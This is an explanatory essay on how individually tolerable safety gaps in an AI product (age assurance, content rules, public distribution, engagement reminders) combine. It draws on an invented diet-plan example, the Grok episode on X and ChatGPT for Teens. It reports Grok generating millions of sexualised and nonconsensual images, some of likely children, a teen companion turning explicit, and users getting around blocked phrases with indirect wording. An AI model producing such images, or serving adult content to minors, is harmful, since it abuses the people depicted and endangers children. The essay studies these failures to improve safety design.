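# Assessing how moderate safety gaps compound across an AI product

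## What an AI product consists of and when a safety gap is called tolerable

An AI product consists of a model and the accounts, settings, filters, sharing functions, notifications and interface around it. The model is the trained program that turns a prompt into text, an image or an action. ChatGPT is a product and GPT-5.6 is a family of models, and different products can use different versions from the same family. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT new versions of GPT-5.6, but people using GPT-5.6 through the coding tool Codex stayed on the July versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

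Much of what protects a user sits outside the model. Google (2026) calls these parts "out-of-model mitigations" and gives safety filters and conditional system instructions as examples. Someone also has to decide who the user is, which rules apply to them, who else sees the output and what brings the user back. At a large company, different teams usually make these decisions. Each team can reasonably judge that a weakness in its own part is small enough to tolerate, but those judgments don't establish that a product with many such weaknesses is safe enough.

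### Why a safe model does not make a safe product

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the argument its best-known form in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open a link. Only the linked page is malicious, and the model never receives it, so a model could refuse to write all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The defence has to be placed where the missing information is available, in this case in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

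Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also want the model itself to refuse to produce output that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way do not help. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor never called model training useless.

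Later writers have extended the argument from misuse to ordinary operation. Drawing on their experience at Microsoft, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that a product can inherit a model's risk without inheriting the safety conclusion drawn from testing the model. The product may be safer than those tests suggest, because access controls may make a model's failure harmless. It may also be less safe, as when a security assistant summarises its scans accurately but has never scanned the machines that matter.

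*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a case in which no single component obviously breaks. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classifier flags a crisis, and the model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report on someone who was briefly stressed. An auditor who checked each component separately might well pass them all.

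The case is invented, and neither paper measures how often such cases occur. But engineers in aerospace and the car industry reached a similar view earlier. According to *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025), the discipline of system safety treats safety as a property of the whole system, so a car's safety depends partly on how its brakes connect to its self-driving software.

Tests of models also tend to ignore who is asking, which is the main criticism in *Safe for Whom?* (2025). Many tests reach the model through an access route that ordinary users never use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) concludes that a good score obtained that way cannot show whether the safety mechanisms work in the interface people use.

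### One request, four parts

Suppose a company adds a chatbot to its social app's feed. Anyone can tag the bot under a post, and it replies in the thread, much like Grok on X. A fifteen-year-old tags it and asks for a plan to lose eight kilos before the summer holidays.

*Identity* is the part of a product that determines who the user is, above all whether they are an adult or a minor, before the model responds. The teenager entered a false birth year when opening the account. The company also estimates age from behaviour, but its estimate for the teenager is "probably adult". OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a similar system in ChatGPT, which uses a model that combines behavioural and account-level signals. An accounts or age-assurance team would normally own identity.

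The category determines which content rules apply. *Content policy* means the rules on what the product may produce and the training, prompts and filters that enforce them. In the invented app, a known minor who asks about fast weight loss gets a refusal and a suggestion to talk to a parent or a doctor. An adult gets a strict meal plan with a line of caution, and so does the fifteen-year-old. A trust-and-safety team would normally own the rules, while the people who train the model implement some of them. These two groups can be quite separate. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card, the specialists who try to provoke bad output work in Trust & Safety, outside the model's development team, which receives their "high-level findings".

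The meal plan then appears in the thread, where classmates can read it. *Distribution* covers how output reaches people other than the user who asked for it. The post collects replies, and the ranking system starts showing it to other people who linger on posts about dieting. A feed team owns this part and treats the bot's answer like any other post.

The next morning, the teenager receives a reminder on their phone that reads, "Day 2! How did yesterday go?" The reminder is an example of *engagement design*, the features and training signals that a company uses to get people to use a product more or return to it. A growth team normally handles engagement design and measures how many people come back. The team may well have tested this reminder on people learning Spanish.

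### Hazards, safeguards and gaps

*Harm* happens to a person, as when the fifteen-year-old or a classmate stops eating properly. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. Here, it is the state in which the product gives adult diet advice to a child. Many children who get this advice will ignore it and eat normally. Paris and Rismani use "hazard" more loosely, for any potential source of harm. The narrower sense is more practical because a company can look for a state of its own product and try to prevent it, even though it can't control which users are going through a difficult time.

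A *safeguard* is anything in a product meant to prevent or limit harm, such as the age estimate, the stricter rules for minors, a filter on the output, or a check on what the feed promotes. A *safety gap* exists when a safeguard is missing or fails at some rate. The term covers both because a missing safeguard is, in effect, one that fails every time. For example, there is a gap if the age estimator overlooks some teenagers or if nobody has built the feed check.

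### How a gap comes to be tolerable

No safeguard works every time, so someone has to decide which gaps to accept. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 allows for this by defining safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and society's current values determine what counts as tolerable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares this with the safety frameworks that leading AI developers write for their own models, and objects that in those frameworks the developer decides what is tolerable. Within a product, the team that owns a part can make that decision. A *tolerable gap* is one that reviewers would accept if they judged it alone.

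Teams often accept a safety gap on the basis of a number. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* model card states that the model met the "required launch thresholds" that expert teams had developed for child safety. A less strict approach is to compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol comparable to its predecessor in most categories of disallowed content, meaning that the differences were not statistically significant. This comparison is a fair test of whether safety has worsened, provided the earlier model was good enough and small declines do not add up over several releases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cautions that numerical thresholds of this kind are often incomplete or dependent on context. In the invented app, for example, the age team might have a target of missing no more than one teenager in twenty, but that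 target does not cover what the missed teenagers then encounter.

Reviewers may also accept a gap because its failures look mild. Google DeepMind manually reviewed the losses its automated safety tests had flagged in Gemini 3.6 Flash and found them overwhelmingly to be false positives or "not egregious". Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes a slip of 0.11% on multilingual safety tests as "non-egregious". Some grading by severity is unavoidable, since a bomb recipe should count for more than an insult. But whoever grades severity has some reader in mind. A strict meal plan is a mild failure if the reader is a healthy thirty-year-old, and a grader who sees only the text cannot know about the fifteen-year-old, the thread or the reminder.

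The remaining reason for calling a gap tolerable is that another safeguard will catch what gets through. OpenAI is unusually frank about this in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. In December 2025, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) disclosed that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text than before. The company judged that this did not materially affect users it knew to be minors, because existing protections covered them, and it had added system-level safeguards for other users. Its age prediction model, which would extend the minors' protections to accounts that appeared to belong to teenagers, was still in the early stages of release. A teenager who had given a false birth date and whom age prediction had not yet reached therefore had only the general safeguards.

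In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content, and again pointed to system-level safeguards. The model also did worse on self-harm, but OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in a live trial and promised to investigate the mismatch. With the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI added another mitigation for sexual content and further restrictions for users it believed to be under 18.

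Relying on one safeguard to cover gaps in another is not bad practice in itself. Layered defences are an old idea, and hardly any safeguard would ship if it had to stop everything alone. This reliance is sound when the team responsible for the second safeguard has tested it on the specific cases the first one will miss, and knows that another team is relying on it.

### When every team leans on the next

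In the invented app, the age team accepts that it misses some teenagers, because the content rules stop the worst output for adults as well. The content team allows strict diets for adults, because the age team keeps children out of the adult category. The feed team does not check the bot's posts, because the content team already has. The growth team sends reminders about any conversation, because it assumes a dangerous one would have ended in a refusal. Each team describes its neighbour's job fairly, yet the misclassified fifteen-year-old goes through the whole product without meeting any safeguard designed for that case.

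The reasoning is circular because each team relied on a safety margin that the other had already given up. The age team's errors were tolerable only if the content rules for adults were strict, but the content team had relaxed those rules because it trusted the age team.

The cases that slip through are not a random sample either. A teenager who lies about their age to get adult answers is more likely than most to get past the age check, and also more likely to ask for something that only the adult rules permit. Two failure rates that look small may therefore apply to largely the same people, and multiplying them would understate the risk.

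Tests can rest on the same assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of its under-18 categories, with the under-18 protections in place during the test. This is the right way to test how the product treats teenagers it has identified as under 18, but the results are no evidence of how it treats those it has misclassified as adults.

Neumann and Singh observe that each participant in an AI supply chain typically sees and controls only its own part. They mostly mean separate organisations, and the problem should be milder among four teams in one company, who can talk to each other. It helps to write down what each team relies on from the others. Palia and colleagues want every record of accepted uncertainty to name the person who accepted it, explain why it is tolerable and list the changes that would reopen the decision. If the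 age team had listed "looser rules for adults" as such a change, it would have reconsidered its own error rate when the new diet rule was introduced.

### Two claims and a rival

*Compounding* means that gaps together produce more risk than one would expect from assessing each separately. People can mean two different things by it.

The strong claim is that tolerable gaps can make an intolerable product, so that every part passes an honest review but the whole carries a risk no reviewer would accept. Showing this takes evidence of how each gap looked before anyone got hurt, because after a disaster every gap seems like it should have been obvious. The weak claim is only that bad gaps make each other worse. For example, a product with no working age check and almost no content filter may be more dangerous than either failing alone would suggest, but neither would have passed review. The weak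 claim is much easier to support, but less follows from it. A company that properly reviewed its parts one by one would still catch the problem if only the weak claim is true, but might miss it if the strong claim is true.

An opposing view is that most serious harm comes from one gross failure and that the other gaps mostly don't matter. People seem to assume this more often than they argue for it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a field preoccupied with obvious harms and dramatic misuse, and argues that many of the most consequential failures look plausible and are spread across components. The paper offers a framework but no count of incidents, so it does not settle which view is right.

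The rival view has some merit. A model that produces sexual images of children has done grave damage before distribution or notifications play any part, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor made that case an exception. Palia and colleagues, who don't advocate testing models alone, hold that one verified instance of usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access, whatever the failure rate. If most serious harm is like that, a safety budget should be spent on finding and closing the worst gap rather than on studying how gaps combine.

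It is hard to tell from incident reports which of these views is right. Where harm required four gaps at once, an investigator can truthfully say that each was necessary, then pick whichever looks worst and call it the cause. It is more informative to ask whether that gap would have done comparable harm with the other three closed. If so, the rival view explains the case. If not, the harm came from the combination, and the choice between the strong claim and the weak one depends on whether reviewers would have accepted each gap beforehand.

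## Harmful output on a public feed, as with Grok on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so the newest statements about Grok come from SpaceX. People can use Grok privately, in an app or on a website, or publicly, by tagging the account @grok in a post on X. In late December 2025, X users became able to have Grok alter pictures other people had posted. Within days they were using it on a mass scale to undress women and children in photographs, according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). Governments on five continents then opened investigations.

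xAI offered image editing both on a public feed and privately, and restricted the two at different times. Comparing them can roughly separate the harm from the content failure itself from the harm that distribution added.

### What a public reply adds

Someone who wants a sexualised picture of a classmate from a private chatbot has to find a photograph, upload it, get past the content policy and decide whether to show anyone the result. If the content policy fails, one person has an abusive image. That is already serious, and may well be a crime if the classmate is a child, but the image need not reach anyone else. On X, Grok posted such images to a public feed by default.

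A user replies to somebody's photo, tags @grok and types what to change, without having to find or upload an image. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another then asked for something skimpier. Even a perfect age check would not have protected her, because it checks the age of the user making the request, not the person in the picture.

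Grok then makes the image. This is an ordinary content failure, and it would be the same failure in a private chat.

In a private app, a user who has made an image still has to decide whether to publish it, and may have second thoughts. On X, @grok posted the image as a reply, so anyone who requested an image was also requesting its publication. The reply appeared under the victim's own post, where her friends and followers were likely to see it.

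X's feed can then carry the image to people who follow neither the user nor the victim. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that the platform's recommendation algorithms can amplify such content to "massive audiences". Oregon makes a similar point in the complaint it filed against SpaceX in November 2026. The complaint puts the combined audience of Grok and X at about 550 million people a month, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026). Both sources describe potential audiences. The main counts cover how many images Grok made, not how many people saw each one, so the feed's contribution is the least certain part of the episode.

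Finally, other people copy the request, because a public reply shows both the image and the wording that produced it. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, with users coaching one another on prompts. People also swap tips about private tools, but they have to do it somewhere else. Protest could attract more requests too. One influencer told Bloomberg that the images of her got worse after she criticised them on X.

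Users on a public feed copy each other's requests, so refusing one request can also prevent later ones. Suppose each published image leads other users to make *r* further requests on average, and the bot grants a share *p* of them. One initial image then leads to a total of 1/(1 − *rp*) images, counting the first, as long as *rp* is below 1. With *r* = 0.9 and a bot that grants everything, the total is 10. If the bot refused half of the requests, the total would drop to about 1.8, a cut of more than 80%. When *rp* is above 1, the number keeps growing until people lose interest or someone intervenes. In a private chat, *r* is close to zero, so refusing half of the requests only halves the number of images. Nobody has measured *r* for Grok, and real imitation is less regular than this model assumes. Still, copying helps explain why a refusal rate that is barely adequate for a private app can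 be far too low for a bot that replies in public.

Unlike a private chatbot, a product that publishes its output also has to take harmful posts down. The student and her friends reported the images to X and never got a response. Silverman reported that, according to Oregon's justice department, nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in one study were still publicly accessible a week or more after researchers identified them.

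### How many images there were

In the nine days before 31 December 2025, Grok posted 311,762 images on X. In the nine days from then until 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. These counts come from a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The jump began on the day Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users seem to have been imitating him, although the editing feature was also very new and would have attracted some users anyway.

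The most quoted figure comes from Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). She analysed what @grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The other top five websites for such material averaged 79 an hour. That ratio, roughly 85 to 1, probably overestimates the effect of the feed, since Grok was also free, easy to use and already available to a very large number of people.

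The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, made the broadest estimate. It used an AI tool to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It counted 12,995 as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. Scaled up, that is about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 of likely children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

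Sampling error has little effect on the larger estimate, changing it by about 30,000 in either direction. It matters more for the estimate of images of children, which is based on only 101 cases and has a standard 95% interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for mistakes by the classifier, which has to judge whether a person in an altered picture looks under 18.

The Center counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition doesn't depend on whether the person agreed to the picture, so 3 million is not a count of victims. Some people surely asked for pictures of themselves or of nobody real.

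Other counts used different definitions. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, looked at 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Oh put the sexualised share at 85%. The estimates differ partly because the 41% figure leaves out men and the 85% figure comes from a single day near the peak.

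### What Common Sense Media found in each part

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, was already testing Grok at the time. The tests ran from November 2025 to 22 January 2026 and covered the iPhone app, the website and @grok on X. Testers used free and paid accounts for ages 13 to 17. In the app, some accounts gave a true age and others a false one. The testers avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers would not know.

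Testers found that Grok's website did not ask for the user's age, while the app asked but accepted any birth date. Grok also gave adult content to testers who mentioned classes, teachers and parents, or said they were underage.

Teenagers who gave their real age got some restrictions, including a more limited chat, one AI companion and a setting called Kids Mode. Even with Kids Mode on, the image generator produced sexualised pictures, and Grok told a derogatory joke about obese people to an account with a stated age of 14. When testers described a highly restrictive diet combined with intense exercise, Grok encouraged them and estimated the calories burned. This real exchange is close to the invented example of the fifteen-year-old's meal plan.

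The rules for the @grok account on X were looser than those for the app and allowed more stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories. If one version of a chatbot is going to be less careful, it should be the one that talks privately with one person, for the reasons given above about copying and reach.

Grok's companions are animated characters that chat with the user, and some are made for erotic roleplay. Engagement features let users unlock clothing for a companion by keeping up a "streak" and raise their relationship level by spending time with it. Push notifications invited users back, sometimes into a sexual scenario. The companion for teenagers, a red panda called Good Rudi, started out within limits, but in long conversations it began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit sexual content.

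Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said in its press release (Common Sense Media, 2026), "What sets Grok apart is how the failures intersect". This is plausible because the findings fit together. A teenager who lies about their age could meet an erotic companion, and a notification could bring them back to it the next day. But the testers did not measure how the failures intersect. They mainly reported examples of failures, not how often each one occurred, and they did not compare versions of Grok with one gap open and the others closed. They also did not show that any teenager had gone through the whole sequence. The evidence that distribution made the harm worse comes mostly from the image counts and from what happened when xAI began to change the product.

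### The January restrictions and what came after

xAI's initial response was to hold users responsible. On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The @grok account did post that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its company had found.

On 9 January (Conger and colleagues date it to the 8th), X limited @grok's image generation to paying users. The kinds of images it permitted did not change, but the number fell significantly. The drop suggests that much of the abuse came from people who would do it only when it was free and effortless. Common Sense Media objected that xAI was now charging for the abuse instead of stopping it, which is a fair complaint about the company's priorities.

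A wider block followed on 14 January (15 January according to Common Sense Media). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues pointed out that these limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

When Common Sense Media retested Grok on 15 January, it could still get revealing deepfakes with a free account and called this relatively easy. Nine Reuters reporters then gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok produced them in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 attempts at the end of the month. With samples this small, the drop from 82% to 67% could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and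 Llama refused all of the same or nearly the same requests, according to the Reuters story carried by the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The reporters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images at the same rate.

By April the public feed looked much better, but it still had problems. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people posted on X over the previous month. None showed nudity or appeared to show minors. Users had replaced the blocked phrases with indirect requests. In June the magazine WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to images and videos on Grok's own website, and dozens led to sexualised material, some of it nonconsensual, according to Social Media Today. Users had posted some of those links on X. A tool's output can therefore reach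 the public even if the tool doesn't reply in public, although somebody now had to take the extra step of sharing it.

The company gave its current account on 23 November 2026, the day Oregon and Virginia sued. In a statement that Silverman quotes at length, it said people made this material by "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" and working hard to get around its safeguards. It said that it had promptly tightened those safeguards, that classifiers now check every prompt and output, and that Grok's protections are designed to block any request for explicit images of minors or real people.

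Part of this is believable, because users clearly did look for ways around the restrictions after January, and no filter stops everyone. But it does not explain the flood of images in early January, when people could simply type "put her in a bikini" and there was little to circumvent. The promise also covers only "explicit" images, while the pictures that Reuters and NBC News obtained weeks or months after the scandal began were sexualised and humiliating but mostly stopped short of nudity. Grok on X is a good deal safer than it was in January. It is harder to say how safe its private versions are, because outsiders can test them but cannot see what other users make.

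Public and private harm are hard to compare because X's public feed made the abuse worse but also let researchers count it and governments react within days. A private tool could do great damage without outsiders noticing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child abuse imagery, found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

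### Were any of these gaps tolerable beforehand?

The strong claim holds only if honest reviewers would have accepted each of Grok's gaps on its own. The ratings suggest they would not have. Common Sense Media judged Grok against eight principles and rated it Unacceptable, its worst rating, on seven of them and High Risk on the other, data use.

Because the principles overlap, some gaps count toward more than one of the seven ratings. The missing age check counts against Grok under both child safety and effectiveness, and @grok's looser rules count under both effectiveness and fairness. The testers also finished their work after the scandal broke, when it would have been hard for anyone to assess the image tool without preconceptions.

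There is better evidence of how the content gap would have looked in advance. Competing chatbots refused the requests that Grok granted, so the industry did not generally tolerate this weakness. People had also been using @grok to undress women since the summer of 2025, months before the flood. xAI accepted the gap by shipping the product, but that doesn't make the gap tolerable, because by that standard every gap in every shipped product would be.

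Distribution is different, because a bot that answers in public when someone tags it is a fairly ordinary idea, and it is harmless for questions about football or the weather. A reviewer who assumed a decent content policy would probably have approved it. Some of the other features are ordinary too. Many apps take a user's word for their age, and many use streaks and reminders.

In this case, an acceptable design feature made an unacceptable content failure many times worse. This strongly supports the weak claim but not the strong one, because an honest review of the image editor alone would have caught the problem.

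### Which single fix would have prevented most of the harm

For the images, the best candidate is a rule against putting real people into revealing clothing or sexual poses without their consent. It would have worked in public and in private, and the examples of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama showed that it was feasible. The flood of public images subsided after X introduced a version of the rule for @grok, but the rule doesn't account for the whole decline, since the paywall had come less than a week earlier and public outrage may have deterred some people. The rule also failed to block some images. Even an imperfect rule would have helped a lot before the flood, though, because each refusal also prevents the copies that would have followed.

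Keeping @grok's images out of public replies would have come second. It would have prevented most of the public humiliation and nearly all of the copying. Users could still have made the images and posted them by hand, as some later did, and the change would not have stopped anyone from making sexual images of children in private.

In Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI over Grok's Creation of Nonconsensual*, a group of attorneys general proposed something in between, asking xAI to let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content. With editing off by default, this would have protected the student at the bar, but it would not protect someone whose picture a classmate copies from a school yearbook. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers in which abusers obtained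 some of the photos this way.

The rival view from the previous section fits the image episode fairly well. One gross failure caused most of the harm, and fixing it would have been enough. The view is wrong only if it is taken to mean that the other parts didn't matter. The same failure in a private app would still have hurt people, but it probably could not have put more than a million sexualised images in front of the public in nine days.

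The harm to teenagers who use Grok is harder to fix, because repairing either the age checks or Kids Mode alone would have achieved little. Reliable age checks would have moved teenagers from the adult version into Kids Mode, where the image generator still made sexualised pictures and Good Rudi eventually turned explicit. A well-made Kids Mode would have helped only the teenagers who admitted their age in the app, and none of those on the website, where users were never asked their age. While Kids Mode was this poor, a company that tested the age check by itself could have improved it a great deal without making many teenagers safer.

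## Age checks that switch other protections on, as in ChatGPT for Teens

Grok's mode for children was so weak that teenagers lost little without it. OpenAI's equivalent, ChatGPT for Teens, does considerably more, so it matters more whether a teenager's account gets it. It launched on 18 August 2026 as a set of instructions, filters, settings and interface features, not a separate app. ChatGPT turns them on for accounts that seem to belong to someone aged 13 to 17.

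In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised extra safeguards around self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. It also promised break reminders, a study mode that guides pupils through a problem, and alerts to parents in some high-risk situations. These features all turn on automatically if a user gives an age between 13 and 17, or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18.

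### One label, many protections

An age check of this kind acts as a gate that determines whether other safeguards apply at all. When safeguards are layered, one can fail while the others still work. If a filter misses a message about self-harm, for example, a parent may still get an alert. But if the gate labels a fourteen-year-old an adult, the stricter filter, the parental alert and the break reminders are all switched off, however well each one works.

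OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* shows some of what depends on the age label. Once OpenAI classes an account as adult, the teen protections turn off and the link to a parent's account ends. The parent stops receiving safety alerts, and any quiet hours or study hours they had set no longer apply. The user can turn the sensitive-content filter back on, but that doesn't restore everything else.

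OpenAI warns the teenager and any linked parent about a week before it switches the account to adult settings, which should catch some mistakes. However, a parent who notices a mistake can't correct it, because only the teenager can verify their age. If the teenager does so after the switch, the family may have to link the accounts again. A fifteen-year-old who has just been given adult settings has little reason to verify their age. If the teenager originally signed up as an adult, there is no linked parent to warn.

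An age check doesn't have to control every protection. A parent whose account is linked to a teen's can turn off the sensitive-content filter alone, and the teen's account keeps its other teen protections, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Adult accounts also keep the general safeguards.

How much harm a wrong label does depends on how much safer the teen version is than the adult version. Suppose that over some period 10 in 1,000 teenagers would come to harm with the adult version and 8 in 1,000 with the teen version, and that the age check mistakes 12% of teenagers for adults. The overall rate of harm among teenagers is then 0.12 × 10 + 0.88 × 8, or about 8.2 per 1,000. A perfect age check would only reduce it to 8.

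Now suppose the company improves the teen version until it harms 2 in 1,000. Overall harm falls to about 3 per 1,000, but the misclassified teenagers now suffer 40% of it, up from 15%, and a perfect age check would cut the total by about a third. So an error rate that was acceptable when the teen version was poor needs to be reassessed once that version improves. These numbers are invented, and they assume that misclassified teenagers are otherwise like the rest, which probably isn't true of those who lie to get adult answers.

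### How to find out how old someone is

The simplest method is to ask users their age, as ChatGPT does when someone creates an account. This is cheap and intrudes little on privacy, but it identifies only the teenagers who give their real age.

Age prediction is meant to catch some of the others. It uses signals such as the topics someone discusses and the hours they are active, and it can override the birth date the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the method "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 100 million teenagers who were using ChatGPT each week, the system would have misclassified about 12 million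 of them.

OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Both points may well be true, but an industry standard reflects how well other companies predict age. A 12% error rate can be good by that standard and still be too high for a product in which so many other safeguards depend on the prediction.

The third method is an identity check, which OpenAI runs through an outside company, Persona. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. A selfie check without an ID has to estimate age from a face, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests software that does this. NIST (2026) counts a false positive when a young person's estimated age is at or above the required age, and a false negative when an older person's estimated age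 is below it.

The best estimators are off by a few years on average, so if the required estimate is exactly 18, many seventeen-year-olds will pass. A common remedy is to require a higher estimate, as in the "Challenge 25" rule that some shops use, where anyone who looks under 25 must show ID. Software by the company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate under this rule in NIST's results of 15 May 2026, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Biometric Update reported rates from 4.7% to 35.3% on one set of photographs in the first round of these tests, in 2024. A decade before that, NIST found that a seventeen-year-old had a 29% chance of passing for 21 with the most accurate algorithm it tested.

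These tests used different photographs and age limits, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is large. A real selfie check may have an error rate higher than 1.7%, because NIST's photographs come from places such as visa offices and border crossings, where an official is present and nobody can substitute an older person's face for their own. The 1.7% is also Dermalog's error rate, not Persona's.

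Raising the required age means more adults have to prove theirs. Age prediction involves the same tradeoff, and ChatGPT is so large that even a low error rate would affect many adults. It has roughly a billion weekly users, of whom perhaps 900 million are adults. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would put 18 million adults in teen mode, more than the 12 million teenagers in the estimate above. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who worry that getting out of it invades their privacy.

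Adults misclassified as minors complain, but teenagers with adult accounts have no reason to, so a company that adjusts its age check in response to complaints could miss more minors without noticing. A misclassified adult loses some features until they verify their age, while a misclassified teenager loses protections and may never learn of it. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would take the safer route and use the under-18 experience whenever it couldn't confidently confirm someone's age (Fortune, 2025).

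One age check can also disable another. After someone verifies their age through Persona, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This is reasonable for adults who don't want software analysing their habits, but it means that if the selfie check wrongly passes a sixteen-year-old, age prediction can't correct the error using later evidence, such as questions about tenth-grade homework.

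### The accounts that said they were 13

The most detailed outside test of these protections is *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch, from 13 July to 17 August, and the rest from 25 August to 28 September. ChatGPT never asked a tester to prove their age.

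To test age prediction, the institute registered several accounts with an age of 19 and used them the way a young teenager might. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They brought up puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies referred to the user as a minor and gave the correct age, but none of the accounts moved to teen mode.

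OpenAI responded that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Until then, it says, users get added content protections that are weaker than those in teen mode. The institute saw no change in safeguards on its accounts.

The test therefore ended too early to show that these accounts would never have switched. It does show that someone can tell ChatGPT they are 13 and spend at least a week outside teen mode. OpenAI has some reason to be careful with stated ages, since adults joke and parents ask questions on behalf of their children. But it could turn the protections on as soon as someone says they are 13, then use its two weeks to decide whether to remove them. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode could get out by verifying their age with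 a selfie.

One part of the product had the crucial information, but another part didn't act on it. Control diagrams can reveal this kind of missing feedback. The gap could also mislead parents. A mother who sees the chatbot talking to her son as a thirteen-year-old will probably assume that the protections for thirteen-year-olds are on.

### What changed inside teen mode

For teenagers correctly identified as teenagers, the institute mainly wanted to know whether ChatGPT would direct someone in a crisis to help. It wrote 390 mental-health prompts, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. Testers ran the prompts both before and after the launch, on accounts registered to thirteen-year-olds and linked to a parent.

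| Share of the 201 responses that included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

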